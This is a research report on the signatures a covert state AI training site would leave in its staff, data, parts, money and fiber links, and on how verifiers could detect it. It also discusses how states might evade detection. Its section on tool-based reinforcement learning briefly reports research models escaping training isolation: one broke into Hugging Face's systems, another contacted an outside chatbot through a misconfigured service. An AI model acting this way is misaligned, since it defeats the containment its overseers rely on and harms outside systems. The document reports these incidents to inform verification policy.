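# Personnel, logistics and data-transfer signatures of a covert AI training site

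## What a hidden training site needs from outside

A covert AI training site is a data center that a state uses to train large AI models and hides from the other parties to an international agreement. No agreement limiting such training is in force, so no site can yet be covert in this strict sense. But researchers have drafted several agreements, and anyone who wants one signed has to ask whether a state could cheat on it unnoticed. Most answers so far concern the building, its heat and its electricity. A site would also leave traces in the people it employs, the data it takes in, the parts it wears out and the money it spends. The verifier is the state or international body that looks for these traces.

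### Training a large model

A large AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected processing units. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called its weight. During training, software feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to make later errors smaller. The purpose of a secret site is to produce the finished file of weights, because anyone who has that file can run the model on other machines, even in another country.

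The nudging consists of an enormous amount of arithmetic, which developers run on specialised chips. The usual reference point is the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Manufacturers typically mount eight of them in a server, and operators stack the servers in frames called racks. According to the Institute for Progress, racks also hold network switches, power supplies and backup batteries. A cluster is thousands of servers on a fast network, all working on one model.

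The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean text, images and other material, which can take a lot of human labour. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and gains broad knowledge without being specialised for a particular task. In post-training, developers refine the model with smaller, specialised data sets and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training needs less computing than pretraining but much more labour, although artificially generated data is now replacing some of the people. Since early 2025, developers have gained more from post-training, and from extra computing while the model is in use, than from larger pretraining runs. A secret project would therefore need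 skilled staff well after pretraining had finished.

A training run that lasts for months will have hardware failures. Operators regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the state of the training process, so they can restart from the latest one when something breaks. A checkpoint from late in the run is nearly as valuable as the finished model.

### Why a state would hide a site, and how verifiers would look for it

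Under an agreement to limit training, each party gives up an advantage on the understanding that its rivals will do the same. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from restraint but neither can count on the other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state that holds back alone may put itself at a strategic disadvantage. The better an agreement works, the more a party can gain by breaking it, because a mid-sized secret cluster that would win its owner little in an open race might produce the world's most capable model once everyone else has stopped. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) counts among the main threats a state project with excellent security and secret data centers that verifiers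 may not even suspect exist.

The obvious way to find a hidden training site is with satellite images. Modern AI data centers have rows of cooling units, lines of backup generators and an electrical substation. Analysts at the research institute Epoch AI use these features to identify sites, then confirm the details from permits and company statements (*Methodology*). They estimate that their database covers about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. But a state hiding a site would publish no permits and make no announcements. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect an evader to build underground or disguise the power use (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*). *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the sea floor as a hiding place. Small sites are even harder to find,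 and imagery may fail altogether below roughly 10 megawatts.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes from such difficulties that verifiers should put their main effort into tracking chips, from the factory onwards, and less into searching for secret data centers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a search would be reliable, because a state could spread one training run over, say, twenty clusters of 5,000 chips each. One such cluster draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and the chips are not physically distinctive. Even if the split made the run 30 percent more expensive, a determined state could afford it. Chips are also closer to what an agreement regulates. When they wrote, more than 80 percent of data-center power went to work other than AI, so inspectors with a list of data centers would spend most of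 their visits on irrelevant machines, some of them in classified government facilities. Finally, fewer than twenty fabrication plants matter for AI chips, which is few enough for inspectors to watch. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centers, but as the less dependable method.

The argument is strongest for chips that nobody has made yet. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips already in the world, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could account for much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips with no known owner. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would need only a tenth of those. A verifier who knows who owns a chip also doesn't necessarily know where it is.

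So the search has to cover people and purchases too, and recent studies differ in how far they go. Harack and colleagues rely mainly on hardware, such as devices that can show what a declared chip has been computing. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three are technical and three are based on personnel: whistleblower programs, interviews and the work of intelligence agencies. Scher gives whistleblowers the highest priority among his measures against covert projects. Wasil and colleagues add customs records and financial intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals, including several of these. They found a registry of chip locations in seven, satellite surveillance in six, protection for whistleblowers in five, and interviews or human intelligence (information from people) in four. Monitoring where AI researchers work and using financial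 intelligence appeared in only two proposals each. None of the categories deals specifically with training data or spare parts.

### The example site

To show how large each need is, this section uses an example site with 100,000 H100-equivalents at one location, drawing about 130 megawatts and running for a year. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, so a site with faster chips would need fewer than 100,000 chips.

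SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, puts the power use of an H100 chip at 700 watts and that of its share of the rest of the server at about 575, so 100,000 H100s need 127.5 megawatts. Storage and networking bring the total to about 150, and Epoch AI adds another 20 to 50 percent for cooling and other overheads. AI data centers typically use only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, so a site with 100,000 H100s would draw an average of 108 to 180 megawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, so 130 megawatts is a fair round number.

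In September 2024, a site of this size was the largest in the world. The record has since doubled every seven months, by Epoch AI's count, and in late May 2026 it stood at about 760,000 H100-equivalents, at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in northern China, had about 130,000 at the start of 2026. The example site is modest compared with the largest sites, but it would still be a serious industrial project, costing between $5 billion and $6 billion at the $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment that Epoch AI uses in its cost model. About two thirds of that would go to servers and networking.

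A site with 100,000 H100s would also exceed any of the training limits proposed so far. SemiAnalysis calculates that this many chips can perform about 6 × 10^26 useful operations in 100 days of training, or 2.2 × 10^27 in a year. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a hard ceiling on a training run, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At that rate, the site would pass the lowest ceiling in about four hours and the highest in five and a half months. A state could use the rest of the year for post-training, or for a second attempt if the first run went wrong.

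### What crosses the boundary

Electricity goes in and heat comes out, and the satellite and power studies deal with both. The other traffic is more varied.

| What crosses | Direction | When | Who outside might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | In | Mostly before the start | Makers, customs officers, hauliers |
| Training data and code | In | Mostly before pretraining, with later additions | Those who collect the data, those who carry or transmit it |
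| Weights and checkpoints | Out | At the end, or earlier for testing | Couriers or network operators, users of the model |
| Staff | In and out | Throughout, daily or in rotation | Families, former colleagues, neighbours |
| Spare parts | In | Throughout | Suppliers, repair firms |
| Failed parts | Out | Throughout, unless the site stores them | Repair firms, scrap dealers |
| Money | Out, through suppliers | From the first purchase to the last | Banks, auditors, intermediaries |

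A state can limit some of a hidden site's contact with the outside more easily than the rest. It can store broken parts on site, and it can keep the weights there if it is content to run the model where it was trained. It might also bring in the training data once, before anyone is watching. Staff are harder to do without, because machines keep breaking and somebody has to replace them. People outside the research team also know something about the site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, mentions data center operators, air-conditioning technicians and hardware vendors alongside the researchers, and suggests that interviews with any of them could reveal an undeclared site.

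### What counts as a signature

In this report, a signature is an observable trace that helps tell an activity apart from innocent ones. Its value depends on how visible it is and how many innocent activities leave the same trace. *MASINT* (2022), a primer on measurement and signature intelligence from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), defines a signature more strictly, as a "unique set of characteristics" that differentiates one item or event from another. The looser definition is more useful here because few of the crossings in the table are unique to a secret training site.

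A trace can be easy to detect and still not show what caused it. During the nuclear test ban negotiations of the early 1960s, seismologists could detect underground explosions from far away but could not always tell them from earthquakes. That doubt made on-site inspections necessary, and the two sides could not agree on how many to allow. As an article in War on the Rocks recounts, the treaty they signed in 1963 did not cover underground tests.

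A truck full of servers is also weak evidence on its own. Anyone beside the road can see it, and there will be customs papers if it has crossed a border, but similar trucks deliver every day to banks, hospitals and cloud companies, most of which do no AI training. The sighting matters only in context, and the most important context is the address. A delivery to a closed mine in a district with no declared data center needs explaining. The number of deliveries matters too. An example site with 100,000 H100s, at eight chips per server, would need 12,500 servers, or 125 truckloads of 100 servers each. Wasil and colleagues suggest that customs analysts compare a region's imports of AI hardware with the known needs of its declared facilities, and an unexplained surplus of that size would be hard to miss.

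Koopmanschap and Barten show that the significance of a cooling tower depends on the building it serves. In the United States, 43 percent of very large commercial buildings have one, compared with 3 percent of other commercial buildings. A tower on a very large building is therefore unremarkable, but an array of them beside a building of 2,000 square meters is an anomaly.

A researcher who stops publishing leaves a fainter trace, because the sign is missing papers. Anyone who keeps a list of researchers could still notice it. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development, so the list would be manageable. He notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already collects scientific literature for its nuclear inspections, and he thinks the practice would transfer easily to AI. He is thinking of people who keep publishing despite a ban,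 but the same records would also show who had stopped.

Researchers also stop publishing for ordinary reasons, such as joining companies that keep their results secret, moving into management, having children or falling ill. If a covert project takes 100 people from a field of 10,000, and another 1,000 stop publishing in the same year for other reasons, then one silent researcher in eleven works on the project, which is a lead worth following. A ban on frontier research would make silence a much weaker clue, because it would give everyone a lawful reason to stop. Scher guesses, in an estimate he calls speculative, that total effort on such research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If nine in ten of the other researchers stopped publishing, the verifier would have about 9,000 silent researchers to check, and only one in ninety would work on the project.

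Group movements are easier to interpret than individual ones. If a dozen specialists in training large clusters leave the same laboratory within a month, and their families move to the same remote town, coincidence is unlikely. A bibliography will show the departures at best. To learn about the families' move, the verifier needs travel records or someone who knows them.

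## Whether training requires a network link

Large data centers normally have fast fiber connections to the outside world. A hidden training site could have them too, but a verifier might notice someone laying or leasing the fiber. The alternative is an air gap, where no network connects the site's computers to anything outside. Whether a state could train a competitive model behind an air gap depends on the stage of the work and on whether all the chips are in one place.

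### Pretraining

Developers count text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token takes about 4 bytes to store as plain text, so a pretraining set of 30 trillion tokens takes about 120 terabytes. Marin is an open project that documents its training runs as they happen. Its largest model is due to train on 18 trillion tokens over about three months, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026). At 4 bytes per token, that is about 72 terabytes.

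A 100-day training run uses 120 terabytes of data at an average of 111 megabits per second, which a good home broadband connection can carry. The site doesn't need even that much bandwidth, because the developers can choose the data in advance and bring in all of it before training starts. If they find gaps later, the additions will be small by comparison.

The finished weights are smaller still. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pretraining a model with about a trillion weights (also called parameters), so that is a realistic size. In the usual 16-bit form, each weight takes 2 bytes and the file takes 2 terabytes. A checkpoint is larger because, in a common setup, it also holds a more precise 4-byte copy of each weight and two 4-byte running averages that guide the weight's next adjustments. This brings the total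 to 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes. Checkpoints can stay in the site's own storage unless the state wants to continue the run somewhere else.

Images and video need much more storage. A billion images at 200 kilobytes each take up 200 terabytes, and a million hours of video at about a gigabyte an hour take up about 1,000 terabytes.

| Material | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 | At 100 |
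|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| Its full training state | 14 terabytes | 31 hours | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes |
| 30 trillion tokens of text | 120 terabytes | 11 days | 27 hours | 2.7 hours |
| A million hours of video | 1 petabyte | 93 days | 9 days | 22 hours |
| Ten million hours of video | 10 petabytes | 2.5 years | 93 days | 9 days |

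These times assume that the link runs continuously at full speed. At that speed, even a slow link can deliver the text in less than two weeks, and the state could then disconnect it. Only a very large video collection makes a slow link impractical. Developers can shrink such a collection by lowering the resolution or keeping fewer frames, and a state that mainly wants a model for programming or science could leave out most of the video. The state could also carry the data to the site on drives.

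### Reinforcement learning with tools

After pretraining, developers teach a model to act as an agent by having it search the web, run programs and operate a computer while software scores the results. Learning to search the web would seem to require access to the live web, which is the best reason to doubt that an air-gapped site could keep up with connected ones.

OpenAI has recently shown that stored web pages can replace live internet access during training. The company states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs with no live internet access, an arrangement it had described a month earlier in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models browse and search a cached copy of the web. According to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, in *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话*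 (2026), the company saves real pages, builds its own search index for them, and uses this offline web in all reinforcement learning for its frontier models.

OpenAI cut training off from the internet to contain its models. In July 2026, a research model got past the company's isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On September 20, another model found a badly configured address-lookup service in its training environment and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

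OpenAI competes on the ability of its agents, so its decision to train them on stored material is good evidence about what a model needs. The practice is only months old, though, and OpenAI has had little time to learn how much it reduces their performance.

OpenAI's clusters are weaker evidence about what a training site needs, because they are not air-gapped. Constantin reports that the company considers full isolation "not yet possible", since its tests need some outside links to run and to be monitored. According to 虎嗅网, the links carry operating metrics, logs and identity checks. A company needs such links when its engineers and some of its software are elsewhere. A state could put the monitoring and login servers in the same building as the chips, but the engineers who read the metrics would then have to work there too, adding to the site's headcount.

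An offline copy of the web is also a manageable size. A billion saved pages at 100 kilobytes each would take up 100 terabytes, a little less than the pretraining text. The pages would go out of date, but a model can learn how to search from old pages as well as from new ones.

Saved pages are less useful for training on tasks that change something, such as placing an order or editing a shared document. The training site needs working replicas of websites for these tasks. WebArena, an independent research project, provides a shopping site, a forum, a content-management system and a platform for collaborative programming, along with tools such as a map and a wiki. Anyone can run them on their own machines. The software checks whether the agent has completed its task, for example by looking for a code repository it was supposed to create. A state could build many more such replicas, but they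 can't supply the behavior of real users, and a model trained only on replicas may be clumsier when it first deals with real people.

Programming tasks raise a similar difficulty, because programmers constantly download software components that others have written. OpenAI kept an internal service for fetching them, and in July its model reached the internet through that service. Such a service is a network link, so an air-gapped site would have to store a full copy of the components it might need and bring in updates from time to time.

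Some post-training also uses human judgments of the model's answers. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 gigabytes, and the ratings take up less. If the raters work elsewhere, the answers have to go out and the ratings have to come back, perhaps once a week, and both would fit on a memory stick.

### Evaluation and use

Developers test a model by giving it questions and tasks and scoring the results. The test material usually amounts to gigabytes and can arrive with the training data. Testing, like training, does not require live network access. According to Constantin, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cut live access for all its internal evaluations on October 9, 2026.

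A secret site could run only a limited version of the staff trial that OpenAI holds after these tests. Before a public release, OpenAI lets its staff use the new model in their real work, outside the isolation. The model can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal Slack messages, as 日本時事新聞 reports, and the company considers the model's behavior when it decides on release. Engineers at a secret site could also try the model in their own work, but there would be fewer of them and their tasks would be less varied, so the state might release a model with faults that a wider trial would have caught. It could instead copy the weights to another place for a wider trial, but more people might then learn of the model.

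A model that serves outside users does need a link, though the volume of data is modest. If 100,000 people used the model at once and each received 50 tokens a second, the text would come to about 160 megabits per second. Users expect an answer within seconds, so the link has to be up all the time and a courier cannot replace it. An agent that works on live websites or attacks foreign networks also needs a constant link.

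That link need not be at the training site. The state can take 2 terabytes of weights out once and run the model in an ordinary data center, where a connection attracts no attention. The verifier would then have to detect the model at that data center or through the model's users. Some uses need no link anywhere. If officials want the model to spend two weeks on an engineering problem, they can bring the question to the site on a drive and carry the answer out, because another day's delay hardly matters.

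### Several sites training one model

In the cases described so far, all the chips are in one place. The twenty small clusters in Scher and Thiergart's example are in separate places, so they would have to keep exchanging data throughout the training run.

In ordinary training, groups of chips process different examples at the same time. Each group computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives which way to change that weight and how strongly. The groups average their gradients, adjust the weights identically and go on to the next step. For a trillion-parameter model in 16-bit form, the gradient is 2 terabytes.

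If two sites share such a run and each step takes ten seconds, they need 1.6 terabits per second in each direction, or sixteen 100-gigabit links, to exchange gradients while the chips compute. Over a single 10-gigabit link, each exchange would take 27 minutes, and the chips would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. With many sites, the usual way of averaging gradients nearly doubles the data each site sends.

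Low-communication training reduces this traffic. The best-known method is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind, and Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, set it out formally. Every site starts with the same weights and trains alone for H steps. It then subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The sites average these differences, treat the average as if it were a gradient, and apply it to the weights they all started from. They take the result as their new starting point and train alone again. If the model has N weights, each difference takes b bytes and a step takes s seconds, then two sites each send data at an average rate, in bits per second, of

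8 × N × b / (H × s)

At H = 1 this is ordinary training. The table applies the formula to a trillion weights and ten-second steps.

| Exchange | Average rate in each direction |
|---|---|
| Every step, 16-bit numbers | 1,600 gigabits per second |
| Every 24 steps, 16-bit numbers | 67 gigabits per second |
| Every 24 steps, 4-bit numbers | 17 gigabits per second |
| Every 100 steps, 4-bit numbers | 4 gigabits per second |
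| Every 30 steps, compressed 146-fold from 32-bit numbers | 0.7 gigabits per second |

An average can be misleading, because the original DiLoCo sends everything at once and the chips wait until it arrives. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, removes most of the wait by dividing the weights into portions and sending each at a different time while training continues. It also rounds the differences to 4 bits. Clark reports in *Import AI 398* that by early 2025 the developers had trained models of up to 4 billion parameters this way and simulated the savings for models of up to 100 billion.

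Decoupled DiLoCo, the newest version, no longer makes fast sites wait for slow ones. A site can drop out and rejoin later, and sites can use different generations of chips. Both features would suit a state that had gathered its hardware piecemeal. Douillard and colleagues trained a model of 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, divided among eight groups of chips that exchanged each portion of the weights every 24 steps. The run needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. The model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. In separate runs, the results stayed comparable up to 9 billion parameters.

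Larger runs have taken place over ordinary internet connections. About twenty participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that appeared in March 2026, on about 1.1 trillion tokens, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449*. In each round, every participant trained alone for 30 steps and then sent only the most important changes, compressed more than 146-fold. BlockEden.xyz's *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that a round took about 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion parameters, needed 8.3 minutes of communication per round. The company 0G says its own training framework, DiLoCoX, has reached 107 billion parameters.

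These runs are small compared with what the example site could do. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations. That is half the lowest ceiling in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, and the example site could do it in two hours. The last row of the table therefore assumes that a compression method that has worked at 72 billion parameters would also work at a trillion.

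In addition to the idle time, the copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this as a tradeoff for the method's savings. Compression makes the loss worse because rounding the numbers and leaving some out both degrade the gradients, as Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* explains. Developers recover part of the loss by storing what they left out and adding it to a later exchange.

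The loss can be substantial in small models. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect reproduced DiLoCo by training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on four machines that exchanged data every 125 steps. The run needed 20 percent more computing to match a single cluster, according to a discussion of the *INTELLECT-1 release*. For the example site, that would mean another 20,000 chips or ten more weeks. Douillard and colleagues find that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, so a large run might lose less. The measurements so far suggest that the 30 percent penalty in Scher and Thiergart's example was cautious enough.

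Memory also limits very small sites. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, too little for the weights of a trillion-parameter model, let alone the training state. Several sites would have to split one copy of the model and exchange intermediate results within every training step. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) tests ways of compressing those results and estimates that the chips could stay busy more than 97 percent of the time with links of only 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second. But the models were slightly worse, as their loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 2.73 to between 2.80 and 2.82 after tuning.

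The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires states to register any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s. It counts separate machines as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, a speed that few buildings other than data centers have. Three of the rates in the table are below that. The treaty also covers slower networks whose machines work together on one task, but an inspector who found a single small site might not be able to prove that it belonged to such a network. MIRI, the institute behind the draft, has since used a simulator to study this loophole in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which proposes to require registration above 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory as well. By its estimate, this would nearly double an evader's costs and require five times as many sites. Technicians would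 then have to visit tens of thousands of sites.

So a state that splits a run can use slower, more ordinary-looking links, but it still needs links. If couriers carried the updates between sites once a day, each site would train alone for 8,640 ten-second steps between exchanges, almost seventy times the interval at which Prime Intellect measured its 20 percent loss. A state that insists on air gaps could still give separate jobs to separate sites, with pretraining at one and reinforcement learning at another, because only a copy of the weights has to pass between them. Each job would then have to fit on the chips at one site.

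## How fiber links to a secret site can be detected

A state that connects its training site to anything will almost certainly use optical fiber, a strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. One pair of strands can carry tens of terabits per second, more than two sites would need even to exchange gradients at every training step, so a cable about as thick as a finger is enough. The cable is invisible once buried, so most of the evidence comes from the work of installing it and from the people who own and repair it.

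### Building a new route

The table sets out the steps in building a long-haul route, which is one that runs between cities. The durations are rough.

| Step | Who can see it | How long the trace lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Route survey | Surveyors, landowners, local officials | Weeks in the field, much longer on paper |
| Permits and rights of way | Permit offices, railways, landowners | Months or years, and permanently where records are public |
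| Trenching | Passers-by, satellite analysts | Days at any one spot, then a scar that fades |
| Pulling cable through existing ducts | The ducts' owner, road users | Hours or days at each access point |
| Amplifier huts | Passers-by, satellite analysts | As long as the route operates |
| Terminal equipment | Its maker, installers, staff at both ends | Days to install, years in purchase records |
| Repairs | Repair crews, the cable's owner | Hours, at unpredictable times |

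American fiber builders spend much of their time on paperwork. *You Think Building Long-Haul Fiber Is Easy?*, by Jorgensen, who runs long-haul construction at the large fiber company Zayo, mentions hundreds of permits and a nine-month review by the federal agency that manages public land. For Zayo's route between Prineville, Oregon, and Reno, Nevada, the engineering firm Stantec worked with seven Native American tribes and evaluated more than 200 cultural sites. Some of this paperwork is public. DeployCom's *Alaska FiberOptic Project Segment 1* (2024), which the state of Alaska has posted online, maps the cable's path, the drilling points and the equipment shelters.

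Payment disputes also create records. Jorgensen writes that when one of Zayo's contractors went bankrupt, unpaid subcontractors filed claims against the railroad land that the cable crossed, and the railroads halted the work for months.

A state can exempt a secret project from permits and classify the plans, so a verifier should expect far fewer documents than Zayo produces. But the cable still has to cross land that somebody manages. According to Lightwave's *Installing a fiber-optic network*, builders who laid a national network in Germany in 1999 followed the highways through 15 regions with differing requirements. An order from the capital could replace the regional approvals, but regional officials would still have to know where to forbid digging.

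The trench is a poor target for satellites. *Long Haul Running Line Construction Specifications*, from the website of California's utility regulator (CPUC), requires at least 42 inches of cover over the conduit and 48 inches under roads. A crew can reach that depth with a narrow cut, which it refills as it moves on. The scar may vanish within a growing season in farmland but can last for years in desert. A fresh scar that ends at a suspicious building would be a good lead, but a trench for a water pipe or an electric cable looks much the same from above.

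If a road or railway already has empty ducts, the crew can pull the cable through from one access chamber to the next, and satellite images will show at most a few vans. But the owner of the ducts will know. Qwest, then a large American telephone company, assigned a field engineer to check its records and verify the route with the customer even for space on its poles (Qwest, 2005).

Amplifier huts are easier to find. Fiber loses about 0.2 decibels of light per kilometer, so only about 1 percent of the light is left after 100 kilometers. Operators therefore boost the signal every 80 to 100 kilometers, as Meta (2025) explains in an account of its own huts. The huts are unmanned and often remote, with diesel generators, batteries and a chain-link fence. A heavy crane usually sets them in place.

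Three recent American routes indicate how many huts a long fiber link needs. Network Connex's *Protecting Time to Revenue Across ILA Hut Deployment* (2026) describes 16 huts along about 700 miles, to be installed in twelve months. TeleInfoToday (2025) reports 13 on a 622-mile Zayo route, and JSA's *LSC Supports AI Innovation With New Dark Fiber Route* announces eight on 500 miles between St. Louis and Tulsa. Each hut needs electricity and must be roughly the right distance from the last one, which limits the choice of land. Jorgensen recalls that Zayo once had to buy a horse ranch to get a single hut site.

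A line of such huts leading toward an empty district would be worth investigating. Their construction may become harder to detect, though, because Meta has been designing a hut that arrives in flat panels and takes three or four days to assemble, if possible without a crane.

A short link needs no amplifier huts. According to SemiAnalysis, three of Google's data center sites in Iowa and Nebraska are about 15 miles apart, well within the reach of an unamplified signal. A hidden site 50 kilometers from an existing telephone exchange wouldn't need huts either. If it draws its power from the grid, it may not need a trench, because high-voltage lines often have optical fibers inside the wire that protects them from lightning. Construction evidence is therefore strong for a long new route across open country but weak for a site near existing infrastructure, where most large sites are.

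The builder has less choice at sea, because few ships can lay cable. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, there are around 60 cable-laying ships in the world, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cable that an underwater site would also need. Commercial ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, so a verifier could track most of this fleet remotely.

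### Leasing dark fiber

A state can avoid most of the construction by leasing dark fiber, which is fiber already in the ground that the customer lights with its own equipment. AI companies commonly do this. *Verizon scores $1 billion Google deal to connect its data centers* (Cawley, 2026) describes one such contract from July 2026.

The fiber's owner learns much about a link from ordering and installation. Under the terms in Verizon's *Dark Fiber* (2022), an order gives the two locations and the estimated length of the route between them. The customer must give Verizon access to survey the premises, normally within 210 days, and must have the equipment room ready within a year. Under FiberLight's *Dark Fiber Lease Product Rider* (2023), the order also gives the number of strands. FiberLight, which operates in Texas and several eastern states, joins the fibers on its main cable itself. It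 then tests them from both ends with a reflectometer, which times the reflections of a light pulse to measure the distance to every joint and to the far end. The customer then receives drawings of the finished route, and FiberLight has the same information.

On a long route the customer also has to put amplifiers in the owner's huts. FiberLight rents out the space, supplies the power and escorts visitors. The only label it allows on the equipment is an identification plate, which must list emergency contacts with telephone numbers. The power the customer orders roughly indicates how much equipment is there, and the telephone numbers could lead an investigator to the people who run it.

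The carrier and customer remain in contact after the link is working. Verizon tries to repair a cut cable within 14 hours, and its technicians may need access to the customer's building to do so. Verizon can also ask for information showing that the customer is using the fiber lawfully. If an agreement made secret training illegal, a verifier might persuade carriers to request this information.

The fiber's owner does not learn what the customer sends. It usually does not know how much, either, because owners such as FiberLight and Verizon supply no transmission equipment and have no traffic meter on the line. A customer who buys a managed data service reveals more, because the carrier runs the equipment and can measure all the traffic.

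Outsiders can sometimes read fiber contracts. Williams and Cogent's *Dark Fiber IRU Agreement* (2000) is available as an exhibit to a company filing. It includes a map and list of the main segments and an annex on equipment space, but omits some terms that the companies regard as private. An IRU, or "indefeasible right of use", is a long lease that the owner cannot easily revoke. A front company could sign such a contract to hide the real customer's name, but the carrier would still need the address to bring the fiber there. A carrier employee with access to the order system could look for high-capacity orders to places with no declared data center, and would not need to know anything about AI.

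All these terms come from private American carriers, and they would expose a state with its own carrier or military network much less. Such a state can classify the orders, use engineers with security clearances and file nothing with a regulator. If the site is on a military base, the connection needs no cover story. The state may not need new cable, either. Nokia's *Optical networks for defense* describes keeping several users' traffic separate on one shared physical network, so the training site could be added to an existing network as another user.

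This kind of secrecy still depends on the people who assign the fibers, install the terminals and respond when a digger cuts the cable. They may not know what the site does, but they know where it is and that it is important enough to connect. Foreign intelligence services already take an interest in military networks, so they are more likely to try to recruit those networks' staff than a commercial carrier's. Choosing a military network probably makes company records nearly useless to a verifier, but human sources and signals intelligence remain available.

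### What encryption hides

Scher and Thiergart include signals intelligence, which is information from intercepted communications, among the ways to find hidden AI computing, and suggest directing it at AI developers, data centers and chip producers. To measure the traffic on a fiber, an agency needs a tap on the cable or access to the equipment at one end. Such taps exist. Banz (2024), writing for a company that sells encryption equipment, points to the large-scale interception that Edward Snowden revealed. But a short cable deep inside a closed country is much harder to reach than an international one.

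A competent state will encrypt the link, so the agency will be unable to read the data, but it may still learn a lot from the traffic pattern. Network equipment divides data into frames, each with a source address, a destination address and a payload. MACsec, the common standard for encrypting this type of link, scrambles the payload but leaves both addresses readable, according to a draft from the standards body IEEE. An observer can also see the size, timing and frequency of the frames. Fedyk and Seaman (2022) warn in *MAC Privacy Protection Overview* that this can be enough to identify applications and how active they are.

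A training run split across sites could produce a recognizable traffic pattern. If two sites exchange updates every 24 steps and a step takes ten seconds, similar amounts of data pass in both directions every four minutes, day and night, for months. By contrast, a company that backs up its files at night sends most of the data one way. A single site that does all the training is harder to recognize because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, its distinctive traffic stays on the internal network.

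The state can also hide the pattern of its traffic. IEEE's *802.1AEdk*, an amendment to the MACsec standard, lets the sender pack several frames into one, add padding and conceal the original addresses. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *MAC Privacy Linux* software uses it to change the apparent source, destination, timing and volume of traffic. Banz recommends encrypting at the physical layer, where the equipment typically sends an unbroken stream of bits whether or not there is anything to transmit. Padding uses up capacity, but a hidden site can spare it. Pretraining data needs 111 megabits per second, so almost 99 percent of the traffic on a 10-gigabit link could be filler.

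If a link is encrypted and padded, the agency can learn the maximum amount of data it might have carried but not the actual amount. Encryption and padding don't hide the cable, however. Anyone who finds it can in principle follow it to both ends, and light in the fiber shows that someone is using it. MIRI similarly argues that operators who divide a training run among many small sites could disguise the traffic and add misleading data, but that an inspection of one site might still turn up evidence that leads to the others.

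### A declared network for comparison

Microsoft has built the best-documented network for joining AI campuses. In November 2025 it announced it had connected its new data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles and five states apart, according to GeekWire. The two are meant to work on the same training jobs, with more sites joining later. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives the total as 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, some new and some acquired years earlier and repurposed.

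Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) measures the company's 120,000 miles of fiber in "fiber miles", which count every strand in a cable separately, so the trenches are much shorter. If all of the fiber ran between Wisconsin and Atlanta, it would make a single cable of about 170 strands. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) puts the planned capacity at over 300 terabits per second, with room to grow beyond 10,000.

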